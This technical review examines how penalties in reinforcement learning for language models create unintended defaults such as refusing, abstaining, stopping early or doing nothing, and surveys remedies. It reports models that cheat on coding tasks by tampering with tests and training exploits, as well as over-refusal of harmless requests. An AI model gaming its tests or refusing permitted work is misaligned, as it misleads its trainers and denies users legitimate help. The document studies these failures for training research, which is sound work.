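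Most of the habits on the first list pad a reply, but after the retraining the model developed almost the opposite habit of sometimes ending a conversation with a single word, such as "Night." The new reward model may have learned to prefer short replies in general rather than replies without padding.

Examples of past faults had a better effect in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Its developers wrote training examples based on cases in which the model had cheated on coding tasks, and found that they improved its alignment.

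Besides relying on this generalization, they had an agent search the training environments for exploits. It found many that had not appeared in training and that their earlier cleanup had missed. They repeated the process until the agent could no longer find one that worked. This extends the prohibition to exploits they had not foreseen, but only to those the agent is able to find. A more capable model might still find others.

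A single penalty can be enough if it covers the whole class of unwanted acts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses arithmetic puzzles that a model can either solve or cheat on by tampering with the test. The study took a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to cheat and applied a flat penalty each time it detected cheating. The model's rate of real solutions recovered and kept improving throughout training. Two prompt-based interventions did worse. The stricter one reduced the rate of real solutions to zero, and the more lenient one left it near 40%.

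The penalty probably worked well because the researchers could check whether the model had really solved the puzzle, so they could detect cheating without a list of known tricks. Trainers who penalize flattery or padded prose rarely have such a check.

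## Refusing, abstaining and stopping early

The substitutes described so far depended on the task, but a few behaviors avoid nearly every violation on nearly every task: refusing a request, answering "I don't know", ending an episode early, and taking no action. Trainers seldom want these as the usual response, yet a purely negative reward gives them the highest possible score.

### Why one reply can replace many

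A model is likely to end up refusing, abstaining or stopping early if the trainer never penalizes that behavior, it works for every prompt, and the reference model already produces it.

Ordinary gradient steps can make a refusal rarer even when the trainer never penalizes it, as they did in the five-reply example. But that example had only one prompt. When a model trains on many prompts, the useful alternative to a violation usually differs for each one, while the same refusal fits them all.

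Suppose a model trains on 100 prompts. For each prompt, it gives a forbidden reply with probability 0.90, a useful permitted reply with probability 0.07, and a refusal with probability 0.03. Each prompt has a different useful reply with its own logit, but all prompts share one refusal logit. The table shows one exact-gradient step that sums the updates from all 100 prompts, with a penalty of 1 and a step size of 1.

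| | Forbidden reply | Useful reply | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| After, if every prompt has its own refusal logit | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| After, if all prompts share one refusal logit | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The useful reply gains the most when the logits are separate, but with a shared logit, the refusal receives 100 small updates at once and overtakes the useful reply. The example exaggerates this effect because useful replies in a real network also share parameters with each other.

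On-policy training cannot reinforce a behavior that the model never produces, even a safe one. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, until it stopped saying "I don't know". They then rewarded it for abstaining on questions it could not answer, but the model still never abstained, because the trainer had no abstentions to reward.

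### When "I don't know" is the best answer

Suppose a trainer gives 0 for a right answer or "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $-c(1-p)$ on average and abstaining scores 0. Always abstaining is therefore optimal, and answering is equally good only when $p = 1$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors.

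A KL penalty changes the optimum. If the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the target distribution would keep the right ones and remove only the wrong ones. On an unfamiliar question, the model can only choose how often to answer. If $a$ is the probability of answering, the best choice satisfies

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{a_{\text{ref}}}{1-a_{\text{ref}}}\; e^{-c(1-p)/\beta}$$

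The table shows how often the optimal policy answers if the reference model answers 98% of the time and c is 1.

| Chance that the answer is right | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

A moderate β makes the model abstain selectively, even though training never rewards a right answer more than an abstention. With a small β, the model abstains on almost everything it is not sure of.

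*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward of 1 for answers that were right or openly uncertain and 0 for wrong ones, which differs from a reward of this kind only by a constant. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, keeping confident answers and abstaining on uncertain ones earns a high reward with the least change to the model. This matches the calculation for a moderate β, although a run that stopped before reaching its optimum could look similar.

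Most researchers who want selective abstention also reward right answers. With +1 for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, answering earns $p - t(1-p)$ on average. This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{t}{1+t}$$

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise, encourages models to guess because abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose that tests state a confidence threshold in each question and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (By their formula, a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3, not the 2 given in the paper.)

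Stating the penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to make models abstain if they have already learned to guess. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is 99% confident. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, and more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

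The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with penalties from 0 to 20. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and errors fell below 2%.

With a penalty of 10 per error, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles by about step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which scores 0, even though a better policy was available. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with a penalty of 20.

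The trade-off was milder on competition mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining instead and found that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

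### How training gets stuck at abstention

Group averaging can push a model toward abstention early in training. If a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, an abstention scores above the group average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65.

Gao and colleagues found that, among the groups that affect abstention, those containing only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. In their run with the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on every question. All rewards within each group were then equal, so learning stopped. They call this the "abstention trap". In their main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the same rewards abstained on 83% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Its share of right answers fell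 from 23.0% before training to 11.9%.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) got much better results from the same rewards in *TruthRL*, also using GRPO. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct retrieved documents and tested it on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and the model abstained on only 24% of questions.

The two results may differ because of how often the models were right before training. Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG, so answering everything would already have earned a positive score. On Natural Questions, Qwen gave almost twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Without retrieved documents, the same Qwen model also gave far more wrong answers than right ones, and when Wei and colleagues trained it in that setting, it abstained on 68.5% of questions on average.

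Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the average over all questions can matter more than the model's confidence on each one. Let $v$ be the logit for answering rather than abstaining, so that the model answers with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. For one question, the gradient of the objective with respect to $v$ is

$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\big[(1+t)p - t - \beta\,(v - v_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

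The bracket contains the reward for answering and a term from the KL penalty. Both are multiplied by $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which approaches zero as the model stops answering, so the KL penalty again has little effect on a behavior that has become rare. The total penalty is also small. If the reference model answers 98% of the time, a model that always abstains has a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from it, which lowers the reward by 0.0039 when β is 0.001.

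If every question had its own logit, training would still come close to the threshold rule when β is small. But in a network with shared parameters, penalties on hard questions can also lower the logit for answering easy ones. The average reward rises toward zero as this happens, so a trainer who watches only the reward sees an improvement.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions where answering every question lost points overall. They tracked 500 questions that the model usually got right. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000.

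The 7-billion-parameter version also stopped answering within ten updates. It stayed that way for about 6,000 more, then recovered between updates 6,300 and 7,900. This was a single run, so it shows that recovery is possible but gives little evidence about when to expect it. In all these runs, the model's first token had to be either answer or refuse. The researchers did not test refusals in free-form text, where the boundary between answering and abstaining is less clear.

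Dividing by the group's standard deviation can later distort training in the opposite direction. Once answers are so rare that a group of $G$ samples contains at most one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the penalty, so the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%. A model trained with a penalty of 9 would then learn to answer questions on which it is only 60% confident, although the penalty was chosen to set the threshold at 90%.

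### Refusals and stock phrases

Anthropic described refusal as an end point in two papers from 2022. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The data therefore contains few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request and, in the paper's words, "only tells models what *not* to do".

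Training on this data made the model score very high on harmlessness, but it could have been more helpful. The paper suggests that refusing is easier to learn than helping, since the model only has to recognize harmful requests and reply with something like "I can't answer that". The researchers would have preferred it to explain why a request was harmful. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for help.

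*Constitutional AI* (2022) attributes some of the evasiveness to the raters' instructions, which asked only for the more harmless reply. For this paper, a language model judged harmlessness instead, using written principles. The resulting models were almost never evasive. But when trained for too long, some responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or ended most of their replies to them with phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which, like a refusal, fit almost any prompt.

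The researchers improved the replies by rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory language and by using several principles together. When the judging model reasoned step by step, it usually assigned a probability near 100% to one reply being better, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This made the trained model's replies less extreme, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that large reward gaps concentrate the target distribution. However, the researchers judged some of these improvements only by reading samples.

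Neither paper tested a flat penalty, since their preference models could score a refusal above other harmless replies.

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, which researchers call over-refusal. Lambert gives the example of early chat models that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal in three open models from 2024, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts that resembled them also rose above 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about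 10% during training.

Lu and colleagues found that the gradients for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that resemble them were very similar, so learning to refuse the harmful ones also taught the models to refuse the harmless ones. The models learned by imitating refusals rather than by avoiding penalties, so the experiment shows how refusals spread between prompts but doesn't show that penalties produce them. The researchers reduced over-refusal by first training the models to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, and they report that this kept most of the safety benefit.

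Lambert says that over-refusal has become less prominent and that the accepted remedy is to change the training data. He considers it inaccurate to blame the training method. Safe completions, which aim for the most helpful reply within the rules, also change what the model learns to do instead of refusing.

### Ending an episode early

Adding a constant to the reward of every complete reply does not change the optimum, but adding one at every step can. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until its episode ends. It can reach its goal in 30 steps, or it can take an exit 2 steps away and lose another 10 points. The table shows the total reward for reaching the goal, taking the exit, and wandering for 100 steps when the trainer adds a constant to the reward at every step.

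| Added per step | Reward per step | Goal after 30 steps | Exit after 2 steps | Wandering for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −30 | −12 | −100 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| +2 | +1 | +30 | −8 | +100 |

With the original reward, the agent takes the exit. Adding 1 to the reward at each step makes reaching the goal better than taking the exit, but wandering is just as good as reaching the goal. Adding 2 makes it best to keep the episode going as long as possible without reaching the goal.

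Even a flat penalty on the whole episode can favor short episodes if every step carries some risk of triggering it. Suppose a coding agent has a 2% chance of breaking a rule at each step. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 64%. Conditioning the reference model on breaking no rules therefore multiplies the odds of stopping at once, rather than working for 50 steps, by 2.7.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied this bias in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent tries to act like an expert while a second network, the discriminator, estimates how expert-like each action is. The trainer converts this estimate, $D$, which is between 0 and 1, into a reward for each step. One common formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, and another, $\log D$, is always negative. Both implicitly give zero reward after the episode ends, so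 ending is worse than continuing under the positive formula and better under the negative one.

In one example, the expert reaches a goal in two moves. An agent with the positive reward can go back after the first move, repeat it and then finish. The discriminator gives no reward for the backward move, but this detour still earns about 37% more than copying the expert exactly.

The sign of the reward can matter even when the reward contains no information about the expert. In one experiment, an untrained discriminator always output 0.5, which gave every step the same positive reward. A simulated one-legged robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because the task rewards staying upright. The positive reward formula failed completely when a robot arm had to finish its task quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations.

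These experiments provide clearer evidence for the survival bias than for early stopping. For the bias toward early stopping, Kostrikov and colleagues point to a method whose agents often learned to end the episode early. Its rewards can be positive or negative, but they tend to be negative at first because the discriminator easily recognizes an untrained agent. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested the always-negative formula directly and found that it failed when an episode could end in several ways.

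Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that ending no longer automatically earns zero reward. The 2020 paper objects that this does not distinguish completing the task from ending the episode in other ways. Cursor's coding model exploited a similar gap by making broken tool calls, which at first were not scored.

### Doing nothing to avoid side effects

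A robot told to cross a room may break a vase on the way. To discourage such side effects without listing them all, researchers have proposed penalizing an agent for its impact on its surroundings. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a weighted penalty from the task reward, based on how much the current state differs from a baseline state. The baseline is often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) compares each action with doing nothing at that step, which, according to the paper, "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty".

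The agent can therefore always avoid the penalty by doing nothing, and the penalty's weight determines when doing nothing scores higher than acting. Suppose making an omelette earns 10 points and breaking the eggs counts as an impact of 0.3. With a weight of 30, the penalty is 9 points and the agent makes the omelette, but with a weight of 100, the penalty is 30 points and it does nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that a larger weight makes the agent more conservative, and proposes adjusting the weight during operation to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

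Krakovna and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 in small grid worlds and reported the best one for each penalty design, so their results do not show how often a poorly chosen weight would lead to inaction. They did find that an agent can act and then undo the effect of its action. In one grid world, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. With some designs, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step prevented this.

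Doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. An agent penalized only for effects worse than those of doing nothing then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a better default, like following the road, but it is difficult to define one for every task.

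### Whether weak task rewards are to blame

One could object that these end points result from weak rewards for doing the task, not from penalties, and several results support this. Anthropic's researchers reduced evasiveness by training on more requests for help, and rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention in experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues. In the example with the exit, a bonus of 20 for reaching the goal would raise the total for reaching it from −30 to −10, above the −12 for leaving.

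Whether the task reward is weak or the penalty is strong is partly a matter of scale. Rewards of +1 and −9 rank policies the same way as rewards of +0.11 and −1, so without a KL penalty the two descriptions are equivalent. A purely negative reward is the extreme case, with no task reward.

But a task reward large enough to make useful behavior optimal does not guarantee that training will produce that behavior. In the puzzle experiment, the model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained every time, although answering some puzzles would have earned more reward. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, right answers to the easy questions earned the same reward in the collapsed runs and the control runs. The model kept answering those questions when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard ones without raising the reward for right answers.

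## Stating a prohibition without creating an unintended favorite

An unwanted substitute can come from the form of the penalty, the updates that apply it, the reference model, or another reward unrelated to the prohibition. Each cause has its own remedy, and fixing one can make another worse.

### Thresholds and constraints

When a classifier grades the penalty, a threshold can give all permitted replies the same reward again, for example zero for scores below 0.5 and −1 for all others. But the threshold discards information, which can cause two problems. A reply that scores 0.49 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.01, so if another reward favors borderline replies, training will move the model right up to the threshold. And while all of a model's replies score above 0.5, lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't increase the reward.

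A constraint limits how often violations may happen and lets training find the penalty that achieves this. Let $C(y)$ be 1 for a forbidden reply and 0 for a permitted one, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable violation rate. The trainer wants the policy with the best reward and KL divergence among those with $\mathbb{E}[C(y)] \le \varepsilon$. The usual way to solve such a problem is to write its Lagrangian:

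$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[C(y)] - \varepsilon\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier λ is the current penalty for one violation. The trainer changes the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$ and changes λ to decrease it. If $\hat{C}$ is the violation rate in the latest batch and $\eta$ is a step size, the update is

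$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - \varepsilon)\right)$$

The penalty weight λ grows while violations exceed the limit and shrinks once they fall below it. Without a KL penalty or task reward in the objective, nothing pulls the policy back toward violations, so λ can fall to zero, at which point training stops changing the model. In the five-reply example, this would prevent the part of the drift toward B that happens while training removes the last few violations.

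With a KL penalty, λ has to stay above zero, because the policy would otherwise return to the reference model and its violations. If there is no other reward, λ settles at the penalty that the earlier formula for $c/\beta$ gives for a violation rate of $\varepsilon$. In the example, a β of 0.1 and a limit of 1% give a λ of 0.46. The trainer no longer has to guess the penalty, but the optimum is the same as with a fixed penalty of 0.46.

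With GRPO, if the penalty is the only reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels λ, so the updates stay at full strength until λ reaches exactly zero.

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) describes Safe RLHF, which maximizes a learned helpfulness score while keeping a separate learned safety cost below a limit. According to their review, it reduced harmful outputs more than ordinary training on human preferences did, without much loss of helpfulness. Their own method also learns the constraints, using examples of good and bad behavior. They tested it in a text-based navigation game, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots.

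Constraining the average score does not fix the problem with a graded score. Suppose $C(y)$ is the classifier score from the earlier example, which is 0.90 for A, 0.02 for B, C and D, and 0.01 for the refusal. A limit of 0.0202 on the average score leaves A with a probability of about 0.001 and the refusal with 0.06. Lowering the limit by about 0.005, to 0.015, forces the model to refuse at least half the time.

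The limit also applies to an average over prompts. A model with a 1% violation rate may break the rule in 1% of its replies to every prompt, or in all of its replies to 1% of prompts. If the difference matters, the trainer needs a separate limit for each kind of prompt.

### Training toward the conditioned reference model

Even with a flat penalty, ordinary gradient steps concentrate probability on the likeliest permitted reply. A trainer can avoid this by sampling from the reference model, discarding the violations and training the model to imitate the rest. If each reply has its own logit, a step of size 1 changes the logit of reply $y$ by

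$$\Delta z_y = \pi_{\text{cond}}(y) - \pi(y)$$

In the five-reply example, the first step points in the same direction as the exact gradient of the penalty. It lowers A's logit by 0.50 and raises B's by 0.30 and C's by 0.12. In later steps, B's logit stops rising when B reaches its share of 0.60 and falls if B overshoots, whereas under the penalty it keeps rising relative to C's as long as any violations remain.

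Filtering requires extra sampling. Each usable reply takes 2 attempts on average in the example, but 20 for a prompt where the reference model breaks the rule 95% of the time. The trainer should collect the same number of usable replies for every prompt, because simply keeping whatever passes the filter would leave few examples for the prompts that need the most correction.

Banning individual tokens during generation produces a different distribution, although it looks like a way to do the same thing with less computation. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ban on "catatonic". If the model writes this word as the two tokens "cat" and "atonic", blocking the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it.

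Even when it blocks the right token, a token ban gives a different result from conditioning. In the earlier swearing example, conditioning reduced the share of replies that open with "Honestly" from 50% to 18%. A token ban takes effect only when the swear word is about to appear, so the model still opens with "Honestly" 50% of the time and then has to finish many sentences in ways that would otherwise be rare.

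Paech and colleagues built a sampler that avoids the first problem. It waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared, goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. A strength setting $s$ between 0 and 1 controls the reduction:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

At moderate strengths, the sampler still allows a banned word when nothing else fits, such as "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries. It removed all 8,000 phrases on a list from the writing of Google's Gemma-3-12B, and a judge model rated the results slightly better than the original writing. Token bans on the same list reduced the quality score to 28 out of 100. But the sampler cut generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. Unlike conditioning, it also goes back only to the start of the banned phrase and leaves the opening that led to it unchanged.

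### Searching for rare violations

Filtering and on-policy penalties both have trouble with violations that almost never appear in samples. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. It trains a second model to produce the replies that the main model might give and that would earn a low reward. The target for this second model is

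$$\sigma(y) \propto \pi(y)\, e^{-\kappa\, r(y)}$$

where a larger κ puts more weight on bad replies. The formula has the same form as the target distribution of a KL-regularized objective, with the reward reversed. At each step, the trainer applies an ordinary reinforcement learning update to the main model and also lowers the log-probability of the bad replies found this way.

In a small test, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2 to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. Ordinary methods quickly reduced this probability and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

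They also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per step, so they gave every method the same number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many updates to the main model. It still offered a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs. This advantage may depend on training almost to convergence under a strong KL penalty. With weaker penalties, ordinary training for twice as many passes did much better than RePULSe.

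RePULSe uses probabilistic inference to find violations, and its target is not the conditioned reference model. Pushing down rare replies can also cause squeezing. Suppose the five-reply policy has already reached the conditioned distribution, except that A still has a probability of 0.001. One step of size 1 against A lowers this to about 0.0002, but also raises B from 0.60 to 0.69 and lowers C from 0.24 to 0.19. These shifts in B and C are worth accepting if A is dangerous, but not if A is an overused phrase. The trainer can reduce the weight on these extra updates, and the KL penalty also counteracts them.

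### Easing off when a reply is already rare

*Gradient-Gated DPO* takes the opposite approach and weakens the push against a rejected reply once it has become unlikely. Its gate is

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(s - \tau)}}$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, $\tau$ is the level at which the gate begins to close, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it closes. The method multiplies the rejected reply's log-ratio in the DPO loss by $g$. With the default values of 0.10 for τ and 50 for α, $g$ is 0.99 when the mean token probability is 0.20 and 0.01 when it is 0.01. Negative preference optimization fades in a similar way, but relative to the reference model's probability.

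The table shows changes in log-probability, in nats, for Pythia-410M on the Anthropic-HH preference data. IPO and Cal-DPO are variants of DPO that train toward a fixed target instead of widening the gap between replies indefinitely.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after imitating both replies | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
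| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO with the gate | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

With the gate, preferred replies became more likely and unrelated replies lost very little probability, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* predicts. But Cal-DPO did almost as well without a gate, so much of the damage may come from DPO's lack of a stopping point. Training the model to imitate both replies first, as Ren and Sutherland proposed, did not protect the preferred replies here.

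The right threshold for the gate depends on the model and dataset. In one variant of the method, the threshold was so low that the gate had little effect, and the preferred replies still lost probability. A gate can also weaken the penalty too early for a serious prohibition. In the five-reply example, the default settings would multiply a penalty on the refusal by 0.03, since its probability is only 0.03. If that reply were instructions for making a weapon, a rate of 3% would be far too high. Gates suit faults of style, where a few remaining cases do little harm, while RePULSe is better for failures that matter even once in a million replies.

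### Correcting the reference model's preferences

If a trainer wants several good replies to be equally likely, the reward has to compensate for their different probabilities under the reference model, which conditioning alone would preserve. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the method proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, does this by choosing a good reply $z$ that the reference model gives often and using it as an anchor. From the formula for the target distribution, any other good reply $y$ will be exactly as likely as the anchor if its reward is

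$$\tilde{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

If B is the anchor and β is 0.1, C needs a bonus of 0.09 and D needs a bonus of 0.18. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without lowering quality in language tasks and molecule design.

MARA requires a reliable way to recognize good replies. If the trainer counts every permitted reply as good, the target gives B, C, D and the refusal 25% each, so refusals become more than eight times as common as in the reference model. Garbled text that the checker misses would get a large bonus because the reference model almost never writes it.

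Inverse probability scaling changes the updates instead. It divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability, which cancels the factor that made likely replies gain the most. For outcomes with their own logits, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k, \qquad p_i^* = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

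where $p^*$ is the distribution at which the logits stop changing. If no reward is negative, each outcome's final probability is proportional to its reward.

This method does not work with a purely negative reward unless the trainer first adds 1 to every reward. With −1 for A and 0 for everything else, the formula lowers A's logit by $1 - p_A$ per unit of time, however rare A has become. This is the same update as minimizing $\log p_A$, the loss without a lower bound that damages models in unlearning. If the trainer adds 1, A's reward is then 0, and the four permitted replies again end up at 25% each. The added constant does not change the ordinary exact gradient, but here it produces an even spread instead of squeezing.

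The version for GRPO estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose a group contains four copies of A, two of B, one of C and one refusal. If A earns 0 and the others earn +1, scaling raises the reward to 4 for each B and to 8 for C and the refusal. The group average is then 3, so the advantages before normalization are −3 for A, +1 for B, and +5 for C and the refusal. In open-ended text, all eight replies usually differ, so scaling multiplies every permitted reward by the same factor and has no effect. The trainer therefore has to decide which replies count as the same outcome.

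In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region. The scaled version found all four and reduced the distance from the intended distribution by about 90%. In a four-dimensional grid with sixteen equally good regions, the scaled version reduced the distance by only 29%.

### Naming acceptable alternatives

A trainer can also name acceptable replacements. Paech and colleagues do this in Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), a method for removing overused words and phrases. For example, Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" in its stories about 85,000 times as often as people do. Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin. One that stops at "Once upon a time, Princess" lists "Elara" as the rejected next token and several others, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", as acceptable ones. The sampler automatically collects these alternatives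 from the tokens the model was reasonably likely to produce.

If $\Delta_c$ is the logit of an acceptable token minus that of the rejected one, the main part of the loss is a weighted average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\right)$$

over the acceptable tokens. The weight of each token falls to zero when its lead reaches the margin $m$, so training stops by itself. Two further terms limit changes to the logits. The rejected and acceptable tokens can move some distance freely, while the loss ties all other tokens closely to their original logits, which works against squeezing.

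On lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases, FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the banned phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. DPO on the same data removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. Vocabulary diversity stayed at 95% to 102% of its original level with FTPO but fell with DPO. FTPO also has a stopping point and separate limits on logits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of naming several alternatives. The removal rate counts only phrases on the list, so the diversity score is better evidence that no single new phrase replaced them.

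The loss does not determine how the acceptable replies share the probability. In the five-reply example, suppose B, C and D are acceptable and the margin is 2. Lowering only A's logit until the other three exceed it by at least 2 gives almost the conditioned distribution, with B at 0.59 and D at 0.10. Raising the logits of B, C and D until each exceeds A's by exactly 2 makes them equally likely, at about 0.32 each. Both results satisfy the margin, so the limits on logit changes determine where training ends between the two.

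### Safe completions

OpenAI applied a similar idea to refusals. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), earlier training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This works poorly when the intent is unclear. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, possibly for a holiday show, a school project or a bomb.

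Safe-completion training evaluates the reply instead of the user. It rewards the most helpful reply that the safety policy allows, which may be a general explanation without the details that would help an attacker. This is a constrained objective like the one above, with helpfulness as the reward. Refusal is still permitted, but it no longer scores as well as a useful and safe answer, so training favors the answer.

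OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and also ran controlled experiments. It found that the models trained this way were safer, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, that their remaining failures were less severe, and that their replies were much more helpful. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

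The new objective brings back some of the problems of graded rewards. A helpfulness score ranks the permitted replies, so it can create its own favorite. The most helpful replies may be those just inside the policy's limits, so those limits have to be accurate.

### Training on beneficial traits

A trainer can go further and reward general good conduct, without listing bans or replacements. For *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of this data into an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run, then compared the resulting model with one trained using the same amount of computation but none of this data.

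The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests, which covered deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and other problems. Training on health conversations alone reduced bad behavior outside health, and training without any health or science conversations improved results on health. The trained model was less affected than the comparison model by prompts to adopt a harmful persona, but was just as responsive to prompts for helpful health advice.

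The model was also more resistant to later training on bad medical advice, but the traits may not be the reason, because the comparison model in that experiment had received no reinforcement learning.

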